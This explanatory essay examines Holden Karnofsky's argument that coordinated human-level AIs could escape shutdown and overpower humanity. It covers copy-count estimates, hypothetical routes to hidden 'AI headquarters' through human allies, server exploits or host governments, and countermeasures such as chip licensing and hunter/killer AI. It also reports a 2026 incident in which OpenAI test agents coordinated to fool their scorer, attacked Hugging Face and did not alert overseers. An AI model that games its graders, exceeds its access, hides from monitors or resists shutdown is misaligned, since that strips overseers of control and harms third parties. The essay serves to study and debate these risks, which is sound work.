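# Karnofsky's reply to "we'd just shut them down" in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined"

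## The shutdown objection and Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky published the essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes, in June 2022. He argues that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower all of humanity if enough of them ran at once and worked together. In the best-known passage, he answers the objection that humans could always switch the AIs off.

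Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the risks of AI. He sat on the board of OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president, and he led the development of the third version of its safety policy, according to Mathews and Goldman's *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (2025) and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Carnegie Endowment, where he was previously a visiting scholar, discloses that he has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

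### What Karnofsky assumes

Karnofsky wrote the essay to open a series on misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that take control of the world from humans and run it for their own ends. He had noticed that people easily imagine someone misusing AI but find the thought of AI itself going to war with humans comical. In *Cold Takes on AI*, his guide to the blog, he lists the essay first among his pieces on this risk, ahead of one on why AI might have such aims at all. He deliberately asks whether AIs could win before asking whether they would try, because he thinks anyone who accepts that they could win should already be worried. Very few things could end civilization if they "tried", and if humans are about to build one, he would put the burden of proof on those who call it safe.

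Karnofsky uses "defeat" narrowly, to mean that AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain all humans. Manipulating voters or putting people out of work would not count. He calls such harms real, but says that if they were the biggest ones ahead, he would probably still be working on poverty in low-income countries.

The essay's whole argument is also conditional. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that humans, "for some weird reason", keep designing AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why AIs would want this, and when readers on the forum LessWrong asked why AIs with different owners would work together, he replied that the question was outside the essay's scope. This makes the thesis much easier to defend than the title suggests. It also means the argument doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, since a reader could accept every step and still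 think the supposition will never come true.

Earlier writers had mostly argued from superintelligence, meaning AI with abilities vastly beyond those of humans. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could hack software across the world, plan better than any human opponent and develop weapons cheap and powerful enough to beat human armies. Karnofsky expects many readers to find this convincing, but he assumes only human-level AI, which can do roughly any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. His AIs win by outnumbering humans and commanding more resources, rather than by being cleverer. His argument therefore still works if superintelligence is impossible or a long way off. It may even understate the case, if one commenter on LessWrong is right that AI would not stay at the human level for long,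 because there is no reason for progress to stop there.

### The objection and the four premises

By the time the objection comes up, Karnofsky has already put the number of AIs in the hundreds of millions. Such AIs, a sceptic might reply, would merely be "virtual": if they started causing trouble, humans could unplug or deactivate the servers they run on. (People often shorten this to "we'd just shut them down". That is a paraphrase, and the words are not Karnofsky's.)

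Karnofsky agrees that the possibility of being shut down would make it harder for AIs to disempower humanity. In an appendix, he says that if the AIs' intentions became obvious to everyone, humans could drastically cut their numbers by attacking or shutting down the few areas that hold most of the servers. But he still thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way to secure itself against shutdown, and then amass enough resources to overpower civilization.

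The reply is short and runs several claims together. Karnofsky does not number them, but they come apart into four premises:

1. AIs come to rival humans in number.
2. They coordinate with one another against humans.
3. Some of them obtain computing that humans cannot shut down.
4. From there they gather enough resources to win.

The supposition at the start of the essay already includes coordination among the AIs. Karnofsky expects them to secure computing beyond human reach mainly through human allies and what he calls an "AI headquarters", and gathering resources eventually requires robots and a power supply. The numbers deserve attention first because the rest of the argument depends on them. Karnofsky expects a *large* population of AIs to find a way round the off switch, and he compares it to a huge, fast-growing nation of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring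 down civilization over the Internet. A dozen AIs in one company's data centre would be much less like that nation. He has a separate scenario for a world with few AIs, but there too the danger comes from their copying themselves until they are many.

### Counting the copies

A copy is one running instance of a trained model, and many copies can run at once on enough hardware. Karnofsky's estimate of how many depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training is the one-time computation that creates the model, while running it, which engineers call inference, is the computation each copy needs to work. He compares this to Windows, which is very expensive for Microsoft to develop but costs almost nothing for one more customer to run. Both kinds of computation are measured in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number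 of operations it performs per second.

He takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, an attempt to forecast AI partly from the computing power of the human brain. Suppose that human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes about 10³⁰ FLOP, and that each copy needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the developer now spends as much computation on running the model as it spent on training it, the sum is

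10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million copy-years, enough for the developer to run 300 million copies for one year or 30 million for ten.

Karnofsky compares the result with some human populations. It is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 6% of a working-age population of about 5 billion. The last figure may be an understatement, because a copy that runs round the clock works as many hours as three people on eight-hour days. Counted in hours, the share is closer to a fifth.

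Neither input behind the figure of 300 million copies is the report's central estimate. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate, which multiplies the number of copies by ten. He also takes the computing needed for training from the low end of the report's range, which lowers the number, since a smaller training run leaves less computing for copies. Karnofsky says that the central figures for both would give a higher total, so his choices don't inflate the result. But the result still depends on the ratio between two guesses about a machine that nobody had built. If that ratio is a hundred times too high, 300 million becomes 3 million.

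A number of AIs equal to 6% of the workforce would not yet rival humanity. Karnofsky calls it a starting point and relies on growth to reach billions. Copies that can do human-level work can earn money to buy or rent more hardware. They can also research how to use computing power more efficiently, so that the same hardware runs more copies, which then do more research. He thinks this loop could become explosive, and that AIs with the skills of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders might build a "virtual economy" that equals or outgrows the one humans run. This is the least supported part of the case for large numbers, because Karnofsky gives no rate for the growth and admits that its speed is hard to judge.

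Readers also pointed out that the calculation works only if the developer still has the computing power after training. A company that owned its supercomputer could use it again, but one reader asked what would happen if the company had rented the hardware and spent 99% of its budget on the training run. Karnofsky granted that the first such model might use up everything its developer had, but he did not expect the shortage to last. He thought backers who had raised money for a speculative project would probably raise at least as much again once it had worked, and that as computing got cheaper, someone would soon have twice the resources that the training took.

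Later developments support Karnofsky on this point. OpenAI and Anthropic do rent nearly all of their hardware, as the reader feared, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. But in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and half to run models for its users, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A company with around a billion users always keeps a large fleet of hardware for running models, so it would not need to find one after training ended.

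### Other ways of counting

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the hardware it then had, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could do at the time, so these are not human-level AIs in Karnofsky's sense, and Epoch did not suggest that they could replace 7 million employees.

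Epoch reached its figure of 7 million by combining two estimates, both based on tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. From OpenAI's hardware and reported traffic, Epoch estimated that GPT-5, the company's main model in 2025, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. The first estimate compares that output with human thought. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output matched the thinking of about 80 million people. But a model may need far more tokens than a person to do the same work, so the second estimate uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needs per task. On software tasks that take a person an hour, drawn from a study by the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, a person's eight-hour working day corresponds to 800,000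 to 8 million tokens, and GPT-5's daily output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

Karnofsky's method gives another answer for the same machines. Epoch's figure for the hardware is about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, OpenAI could have run about 1.2 million copies. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the figure Epoch quotes for the human brain, it could have run about 120,000.

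| What counts as one worker | Workers on OpenAI's hardware in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the figure for a human brain | about 120,000 |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Karnofsky's assumption | about 1.2 million |
| The tokens GPT-5 needs for a day of software work | 2.4 to 24 million |
| The tokens a person thinks in a working day | about 80 million |

The hardware is the same in every row, yet the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 600. Part of the gap comes from different working hours. Karnofsky's copies run for 24 hours a day and Epoch's workers for eight, so his 1.2 million copies do the work of about 3.5 million such workers, which is not far from Epoch's median. The rest comes from uncertainty about how much computation is equivalent to a day of human work, which any estimate of the number of AI workers has to assume.

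Whichever rate one picks, OpenAI could have run fewer than 300 million copies in 2025, mainly because Karnofsky's training run is so large. At 10²⁵ FLOP a day, the machines on which OpenAI ran its models would have needed about 270 years to perform 10³⁰ operations. Karnofsky was imagining the hardware of 2036. If human-level AI arrives earlier, after a smaller training run, his calculation gives fewer copies. With the same compute per copy, 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to run only about 300,000 copies for a year. He partly acknowledges this by saying that a later date would only make his numbers larger.

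Bigger training runs may also add fewer copies than the calculation implies. A LessWrong commenter, who was suspicious of the argument at first but had largely come to accept it, suggested a rule of thumb that a developer spending as much on running a model as on training it can generate about as many tokens as the model processed in training, counting repeated passes over the data. The commenter said this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. If the rule holds, the number of copies depends on the supply of data, and in 2022 the commenter thought developers had at most 100 to 1,000 times more text left to use. The gap between training and running costs would widen for a few years and then level off. After that, more computing power would improve the tokens without increasing their number.

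In Karnofsky's example, 300 million workers processing 240,000 tokens a day each would get through about 26 quadrillion tokens in a year, nearly four years' worth of GPT-5's output at the 2025 rate. Under the rule, the developer would need training data on the same scale, counting repeats. The commenter suggested that developers might get around this limit by training many times on the same data or generating synthetic data, but gave this only a 30% chance of making a big difference. The commenter thought a return to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and produces its own data as it goes, was more promising.

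Even if the commenter is right, a plateau would limit only how many copies one training budget can support, not how many could exist in the world, because companies can keep buying chips, and they are. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Capacity for running AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, has grown faster. It rose 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), so a given amount of computing can now run more agents than it could a year earlier. Karnofsky expected gains of this kind, but he expected AIs to bring them about, and growth figures alone cannot show whether AIs did.

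Karnofsky's two reasons to expect the number of AI copies to grow look reasonable on Epoch's 2025 numbers. An hour's worth of debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer, so companies have an obvious reason to run more copies wherever the model can do the work. The second reason is efficiency research. The leading AI companies together employed roughly 10,000 people. Seven million digital workers would be a tiny part of the world economy, but if they could do AI research, they would vastly outnumber the people who do it now.

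The most recent count comes close to Karnofsky's figure by a different method. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, to calculate how many processors manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027. They concluded that the computing produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of October 2026, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion. Slow construction of data centres could delay reaching these numbers, and the count is of agents running on today's models, with whatever gaps in ability those still have.

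So it is reasonable to expect hundreds of millions of AI workers within the next few years, and this no longer depends on one enormous training run. But Li and Bye were counting the output of a whole industry. In Karnofsky's example, hundreds of millions of copies of a single AI system run on computing power that one developer controls, and it is easy to imagine those copies sharing a purpose. If a population of the same size consists of several companies' models working for millions of different customers, the premise about numbers still holds, but the premise about coordination is much harder to accept.

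## How AIs could get beyond the reach of a shutdown

Karnofsky concedes that humans could cripple openly hostile AIs by striking the few places that house most servers. In his appendix on shutdown, the AIs therefore need somewhere else to run before anyone finds out they are hostile. He calls such a place an "AI headquarters", meaning property the AIs control where they can safely run servers and factories, do research, and build robots, drones and other military equipment.

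Karnofsky calls these scenarios necessarily speculative and offers them only as examples. His general claim is that nobody should count on any particular way of stopping a huge, coordinated population of AIs, including switching off servers. Showing that one route to a headquarters would fail therefore doesn't refute him. The claim's generality also makes it hard to test. He expects millions of skilled AIs to find some way out, without saying which, and it is not obvious what evidence would count against that.

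### Routes to a headquarters

In Karnofsky's default scenario, AIs spread mostly because humans profit from deploying them. The company that builds the first human-level AI runs hundreds of millions of copies. Other firms then use AIs throughout the economy, where they take part in high-level business decisions and perhaps operate cars, robots and military drones. Karnofsky supposes that the AIs are hostile, but they mostly behave themselves while their numbers grow.

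The route that *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes most fully is recruiting human allies. AIs could win people over by deceiving or threatening them, by making them rich, or by sincerely promising to treat them better once AIs are in charge. These allies would buy property and rent servers in their own names. Karnofsky also thinks threats might work on political leaders, or on the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs. This is the most believable of his routes because it takes no ability that human criminals and spies lack. But he doesn't discuss what would happen if an ally, or someone the AIs tried to recruit, went to the police. He would presumably answer that he expects a few scattered incidents, and that the world wouldn't stop using AI because of them.

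AIs might also stay where they are. Companies would already be running them in huge numbers, and Karnofsky suspects that company servers have plenty of security holes that take no exceptional skill to find. AIs that found some could appear to be making money for the company while using its server farm as their headquarters, or secretly paying for one elsewhere. Staying on the company's servers requires no new building or hardware. However, the company could still shut the AIs down without suspecting anything, by retiring the machines or replacing the model for ordinary business reasons.

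A government could shelter AIs more openly. Karnofsky thinks AIs that already operated a lot of military equipment might be able to defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government to help them defend it. Other countries could not then simply send in the police. The host government could still cut the power, so the AIs would need it to stay friendly or to become too dependent on them to do that.

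AIs could also combine these routes. In Karnofsky's example, they deceive a company long enough to recruit some key people, pressure others in power until they control solid military resources, and use those resources to set up a headquarters.

### What would protect a headquarters

At first, the law would protect a site where AIs had based themselves. On paper it would belong to a person or a company, so the authorities may have no reason to look at it. Doubt about the site's purpose would also help protect it. Karnofsky imagines people realising that the AIs there want autonomy, are gathering resources and have done some unethical things, but still not knowing how large the threat is. The AIs could also spread over many sites, some underground and some on machines whose owners don't know the AIs are there. Eventually a headquarters might have so many weapons and human allies that humans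 would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate today to attack many fairly small countries.

These protections are harder to combine than the list suggests, because a building full of weapons can't pass for an ordinary server business. There must be a stage between hiding and deterrence when the AIs' preparations are conspicuous but a raid would still succeed, and Karnofsky doesn't say how they would get through it.

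Size is also a problem, because Karnofsky's claim that a relatively modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs looks wrong on 2025 hardware. At the computing power he assumes for each copy, the machines OpenAI used to run its models that year could have run about 1.2 million copies. To hide a million, AIs would have had to hide nearly as much computing as OpenAI used to serve its customers around the world. One per cent of that computing would run about 12,000 copies, enough for a formidable group of hackers or traders but far fewer than the population of a nation. Karnofsky was imagining the chips of 2036, which should do the same work in less space, and a small headquarters could grow. Still, the AIs in hiding would probably be few at first, and most of the hundreds of millions that make his argument frightening would be in data centres that humans can find.

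Karnofsky adds that once the headquarters was strong enough to go on the offensive, AIs everywhere could start working with it. Humans could shut down the ones they caught, but this would weaken humans too, because they would then struggle to get useful work out of their own servers and robots while the headquarters kept growing. How much it weakened them would depend on how far the economy had come to rely on AI.

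### If humans run only a few AIs

Karnofsky also considers a more cautious world, in which humans give human-level AI only a tiny share of the available computing power. Carl Shulman, who discussed the essay with him, describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The tinder is all the hardware that could run AIs but doesn't. One AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and start earning money to rent more machines. To outsiders, this might look like a group of humans running a trading business.

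Karnofsky thinks having only a handful of AIs would in many ways be even more dangerous, because an escaped AI would have little competition for server space. He is right that building fewer AIs does not by itself make people safe, since the idle hardware is still there. But he leaves out that humans could watch a handful of AIs far more closely than hundreds of millions, and could more easily switch them all off because the economy would not yet depend on them.

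By late 2026 the world looks more like the crowded scenario, with companies buying ever more chips and running agents on them, but recent evidence supports Karnofsky's worry about weak security. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

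### What "shut them down" could mean

Someone who says "we'd just shut them down" might mean that a company would stop a job on its own machines, that everyone with a copy of a dangerous model would stop running it, or that humans would find and destroy copies hidden around the world. These tasks differ enormously in difficulty.

A company can quickly stop a job on its own machines. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model is running and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself goes down, model output also stops, so an AI would gain nothing by disabling it. The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate emergency procedures, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI also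 trains those models without live Internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system decides that something is wrong. If AIs behave well until they are ready to act, the speed of the shutdown matters much less than whether anyone decides to start it.

Outsiders would find the same machines much harder to stop. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that if the United States decided tomorrow to cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. If the firms refused to act, the government's most realistic route would be through the courts. Cutting grid power might not work anyway, because backup generators and batteries can keep a data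 centre running. On-site power did so in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. These difficulties arise even with a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that the authorities can identify.

Many copies would be outside the developer's reach from the start. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. These open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that private models may be further ahead, and Epoch AI estimates the gap in hacking ability at six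 to seven months. Someone might not publish a human-level model as quickly, but if they did, the first developer's ability to switch off its own copies would protect the world for a few months at most. After that, a shutdown would require a great many owners to agree, or governments able to force them.

### Last resorts against hidden copies

Humans would have to know what they were looking for before they could stop AI copies hidden around the world. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercises was to work out who or what was behind the attack.

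Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asked what governments could do if AI had already spread. His paper, published by the research organisation RAND, deals with three last resorts that might reach the whole world and that the United States could conceivably use alone at short notice. (Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, is among the donors behind the work. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings.)

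One option is for the United States to explode nuclear warheads in space, creating a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. At full strength, the pulse would induce voltages high enough to ruin small components in electronics on the ground. Vermeer doubts that this would work. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 of them, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses might also wreck power grids and leave humans less able to fight than the AIs. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that authorities would do better to cut the power to the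 machines if they know which ones to stop.

Shutting down the global Internet would make it harder for AIs to spread and coordinate, but it would not remove them from machines they had already reached. Governments could try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic, but many of those operators are probably outside the United States. The directory that translates website names into numerical addresses is an easier target, because it depends on 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 organisations that operate them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day, and AIs with only the skill of a competent network engineer could use the numerical addresses directly.

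Physically disconnecting the cables would be more thorough, but networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would keep working. He judges a complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available. Even a partial shutdown could disrupt finance, public safety, industrial controls and the armed forces. Humans would then have to hunt down the remaining AIs without the Internet.

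The last option is to fight AI with specialised AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would track it down and delete it. These would do less damage than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse or shutting down the Internet, and Vermeer thinks them relatively more likely to work. A hunter/killer AI could also use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to run on whatever machines it could find. But nobody has built such tools, and a hunter/killer AI independent enough to win might itself escape human control. Vermeer finds that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. He puts more weight on preventing the situation and on governments agreeing beforehand how to respond.

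Policy researchers have also proposed that governments track shipments of high-end AI chips and require features that confirm each chip's location. Under some proposals, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. This requirement could make a headquarters much harder to run, because an ally who bought chips for AIs could not easily keep the chips running after the authorities objected. It would not affect chips already sold without the licensing feature.

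### Which shutdown Karnofsky's reply answers

Karnofsky's reply is about hidden and well-defended copies of AIs. Vermeer's findings support it if AIs already have one or more headquarters. But Vermeer starts from an AI that has spread across the world or is about to, and that can survive without humans to maintain it. He doesn't ask how the AI reached that position, so his paper is no evidence that AIs could move from human-controlled machines to ones outside human control.

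The reply is weakest on how the AIs would get beyond the reach of a shutdown. They would have to recruit people, obtain hardware and copy themselves onto it while their developer could still stop them in under a minute. Karnofsky describes plausible ways to do this but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to succeed before someone notices. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue against fatalism even about superintelligence, because it would still be limited by computation, information theory and physics. Their point applies even more strongly to the human-level AIs in Karnofsky's essay, which would need chips and electricity wherever they went.

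A hostile AI would not need to escape or recruit anyone if its developer released it as an open-weight model without knowing it was hostile. Karnofsky does not list this route. Copies would soon be running on legally owned machines all over the world, and each owner could switch off their own copy, but only if they knew they had a reason to.

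## Whether humans would notice and act in time

An obvious reply to Karnofsky is that humans would see a rebellion coming. Millions of copies would have to agree to it and move some of themselves onto hardware beyond human control, and somebody would surely notice while humans could still shut them down. This is an objection to his second and third premises, that AIs coordinate against humans and that some of them obtain computing humans can't shut down. It relies on his own numbers, because a larger conspiracy has more members who might give it away.

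### Warning signs and civil wars

Karnofsky expects some warning signs. In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines that bugs and other unusual conditions would occasionally lead to humans catching individual AIs trying to steal, lie or exploit security holes. But he doubts that such signs would let humans stop a takeover early, and he compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions. People who hate their government mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, but they quickly start fighting when they see a chance to act together and win.

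The comparison to a revolt is a good reason not to be reassured by an absence of trouble. If each rebel will join only once enough others have, a country close to revolt can look much like a contented one. Similarly, AIs that behave well because they would lose a fight today could look much like AIs with no wish to rebel.

The comparison with human wars and rebellions tells us less about who would win. One commenter on LessWrong objected that people who see a war coming prepare to defend themselves or strike first, even if they can't prevent it. That would be enough here, since humans need to avoid losing. Human rebels can also meet in private and keep their thoughts to themselves, whereas AIs run on computers whose owners can record every message, and current models write out much of their reasoning in words that a monitor can read.

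Another commenter compared a large population of human-level AIs to slaves, and pointed out that slave revolts have historically failed. The commenter argued that humans would know a revolt was possible and would take fairly obvious precautions. The commenter also thought billions of AIs could coordinate only through some kind of AI government, which humans could hobble.

The history is broadly right, but it doesn't settle much. Haiti's revolution, the famous exception, succeeded in a colony where enslaved people far outnumbered everyone else, as Karnofsky thinks AIs could come to outnumber humans. Enslaved people also far outnumbered everyone else in Jamaica, but the British had more weapons and troops and put down one rising after another. Karnofsky could accept this, because he counts resources as well as numbers. But then his AIs would have to build up their resources before the revolt,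 which would give humans longer to notice.

### Seizing computers or lying low

One sceptic on LessWrong argued that a hostile AI couldn't safely stay quiet for long. Humans might at any time build another AI that could destroy it, so it would have to take over all the powerful computers early, and people would notice. Someone replied that it could take over one supercomputer and lie dormant until it had an overwhelming advantage, and that humans would see only an unexplained spike of activity one afternoon.

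The sceptic thought that lying dormant would be fatal for the first AI, because humans would build a second and a third while it waited. Either one of them would eventually attack first and seize the resources it needed to defeat those still waiting, or they would all wait until the technology for a takeover existed and then all strike, leaving each with only a small chance of winning. The other commenter had in mind a wait of about ten weeks rather than years, which the sceptic considered far too short to gain such an advantage.

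If the AIs are rivals, I expect this pressure to push them to act when they are weakest and easiest to spot.

Karnofsky supposes that AIs coordinate with each other. Each new AI that humans build would then join the group, so the group would grow stronger by waiting. The AIs wouldn't need to seize computers, because humans would keep giving them more for ordinary commercial reasons. How visible a plot would be therefore depends heavily on whether AIs would side with each other.

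### Whether AIs would side with each other

Karnofsky anticipates a balance-of-power objection. If many companies and governments have AI, perhaps none of them could bring down civilization, because the others would resist. He thinks this is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI and military technology. But if AIs collectively want something different from humans and are willing to work together, he thinks the outcome depends on how many AIs there are and what they control, compared with how many humans there are and what they control. In that case, ten companies with a million AIs each would be no safer than one company with ten million.

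Several commenters questioned whether AIs would team up against humanity. One thought humans could set "good" AIs against "bad" ones. Another noted that AIs needing human helpers would have to compete with each other for them. But someone else suggested that AIs with conflicting goals might still form a coalition because each expected to gain from it, as humans sometimes do. Karnofsky agreed, and said he would feel "extremely nervous" if his main reason for expecting to avoid catastrophe was that AIs able and willing to defeat humanity would fail to team up.

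The essay doesn't address why AIs would cooperate, but Karnofsky gave another reader a partial answer. He thinks that if developers build all their AIs by very similar methods, there is at least a reasonably high chance that the AIs will share many goals, and a similar chance that they will find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans.

The most interesting objection is about how AIs would come to trust each other. Karnofsky doesn't explain in detail how they would coordinate, but a footnote suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. A commenter asked whether a human could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans, and whether the AIs' overseers would see the mailboxes. The commenter thought that basically every proposed way for AIs to establish trust would also help humans oversee them. If one AI can prove its intentions to another, humans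 can probably use the same proof. So a scenario in which AIs easily trust each other but humans can't check on any of them needs some explanation.

Karnofsky had already told this commenter that nobody should assume we'll have powerful techniques for controlling AIs' aims, and that the essay left such techniques aside. That doesn't answer the point about trust, which the commenter said holds however hard those techniques turn out to be. A better answer is that copies of one model may not need proof to trust each other. Another commenter thought that a million copies of an AI would in effect be a single AI, since they would share their knowledge and make decisions in the same way.

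### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents coordinated on a large scale without permission. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

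The agents were trying to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. One agent coordinated much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

The attack grew suddenly, as Karnofsky's analogy suggests it would. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Then one found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon over 90% were taking part. But most of these agents had switched from other ways of cheating when this one looked promising, and had not been waiting for a chance to attack anyone.

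The agents also trusted each other with very little proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically only on 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 posted keys for checking signatures, and Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

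This supports the commenter who thought overseers could use the AIs' own channels. Before messages were signed, a human could probably have posted on the board as an agent. Signatures made impersonation harder but didn't hide what the messages said. The incident also suggests that AIs can coordinate without solving the problem of trust, at least when they are nearly all copies of one model. About 95% of the agents came from a single internal research model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Their cooperation is much weaker evidence that AIs from different companies would side with each other.

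The findings of OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation are bad news for anyone who hopes that a member of a large conspiracy would give it away. Only a handful of the AI agents considered alerting OpenAI, and the investigators found none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Some agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was unethical, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data, but refusing to join did not warn any humans.

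### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and other agents using the Internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, although responders had traced the activity to agents using a message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, but the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

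The next alert that led to action came on 19 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face the following day. By then the attack was over. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, but do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when the company began stopping the runs.

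The agents executed code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. OpenAI's summary does not report that any copy of a model ran outside the company's own machines, though it doesn't explicitly rule this out. By this account, the agents had nothing like an AI headquarters. They still depended on hardware that OpenAI could switch off, and the delay came from OpenAI not realising that it should.

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate after improving its monitors with what it had learned from the incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, which they did not do on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show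 within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Monitors of this kind work best on AIs that write down what they are doing. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the full investigation, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, whereas AIs planning a revolt would have strong reason to deceive them. Sceptics can therefore point to a fairly cheap precaution that OpenAI had neglected, but the incident also shows that a leading AI company missed the significance of agents that were hardly hiding from it.

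Even afterwards, the investigators could not read all the evidence themselves and had no practical way to do the work without AI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Karnofsky had warned in 2022 that the AIs humans turned to for help might be coordinating with the rest. Nobody found evidence of that here.

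### A step towards takeover, or cheating on a test?

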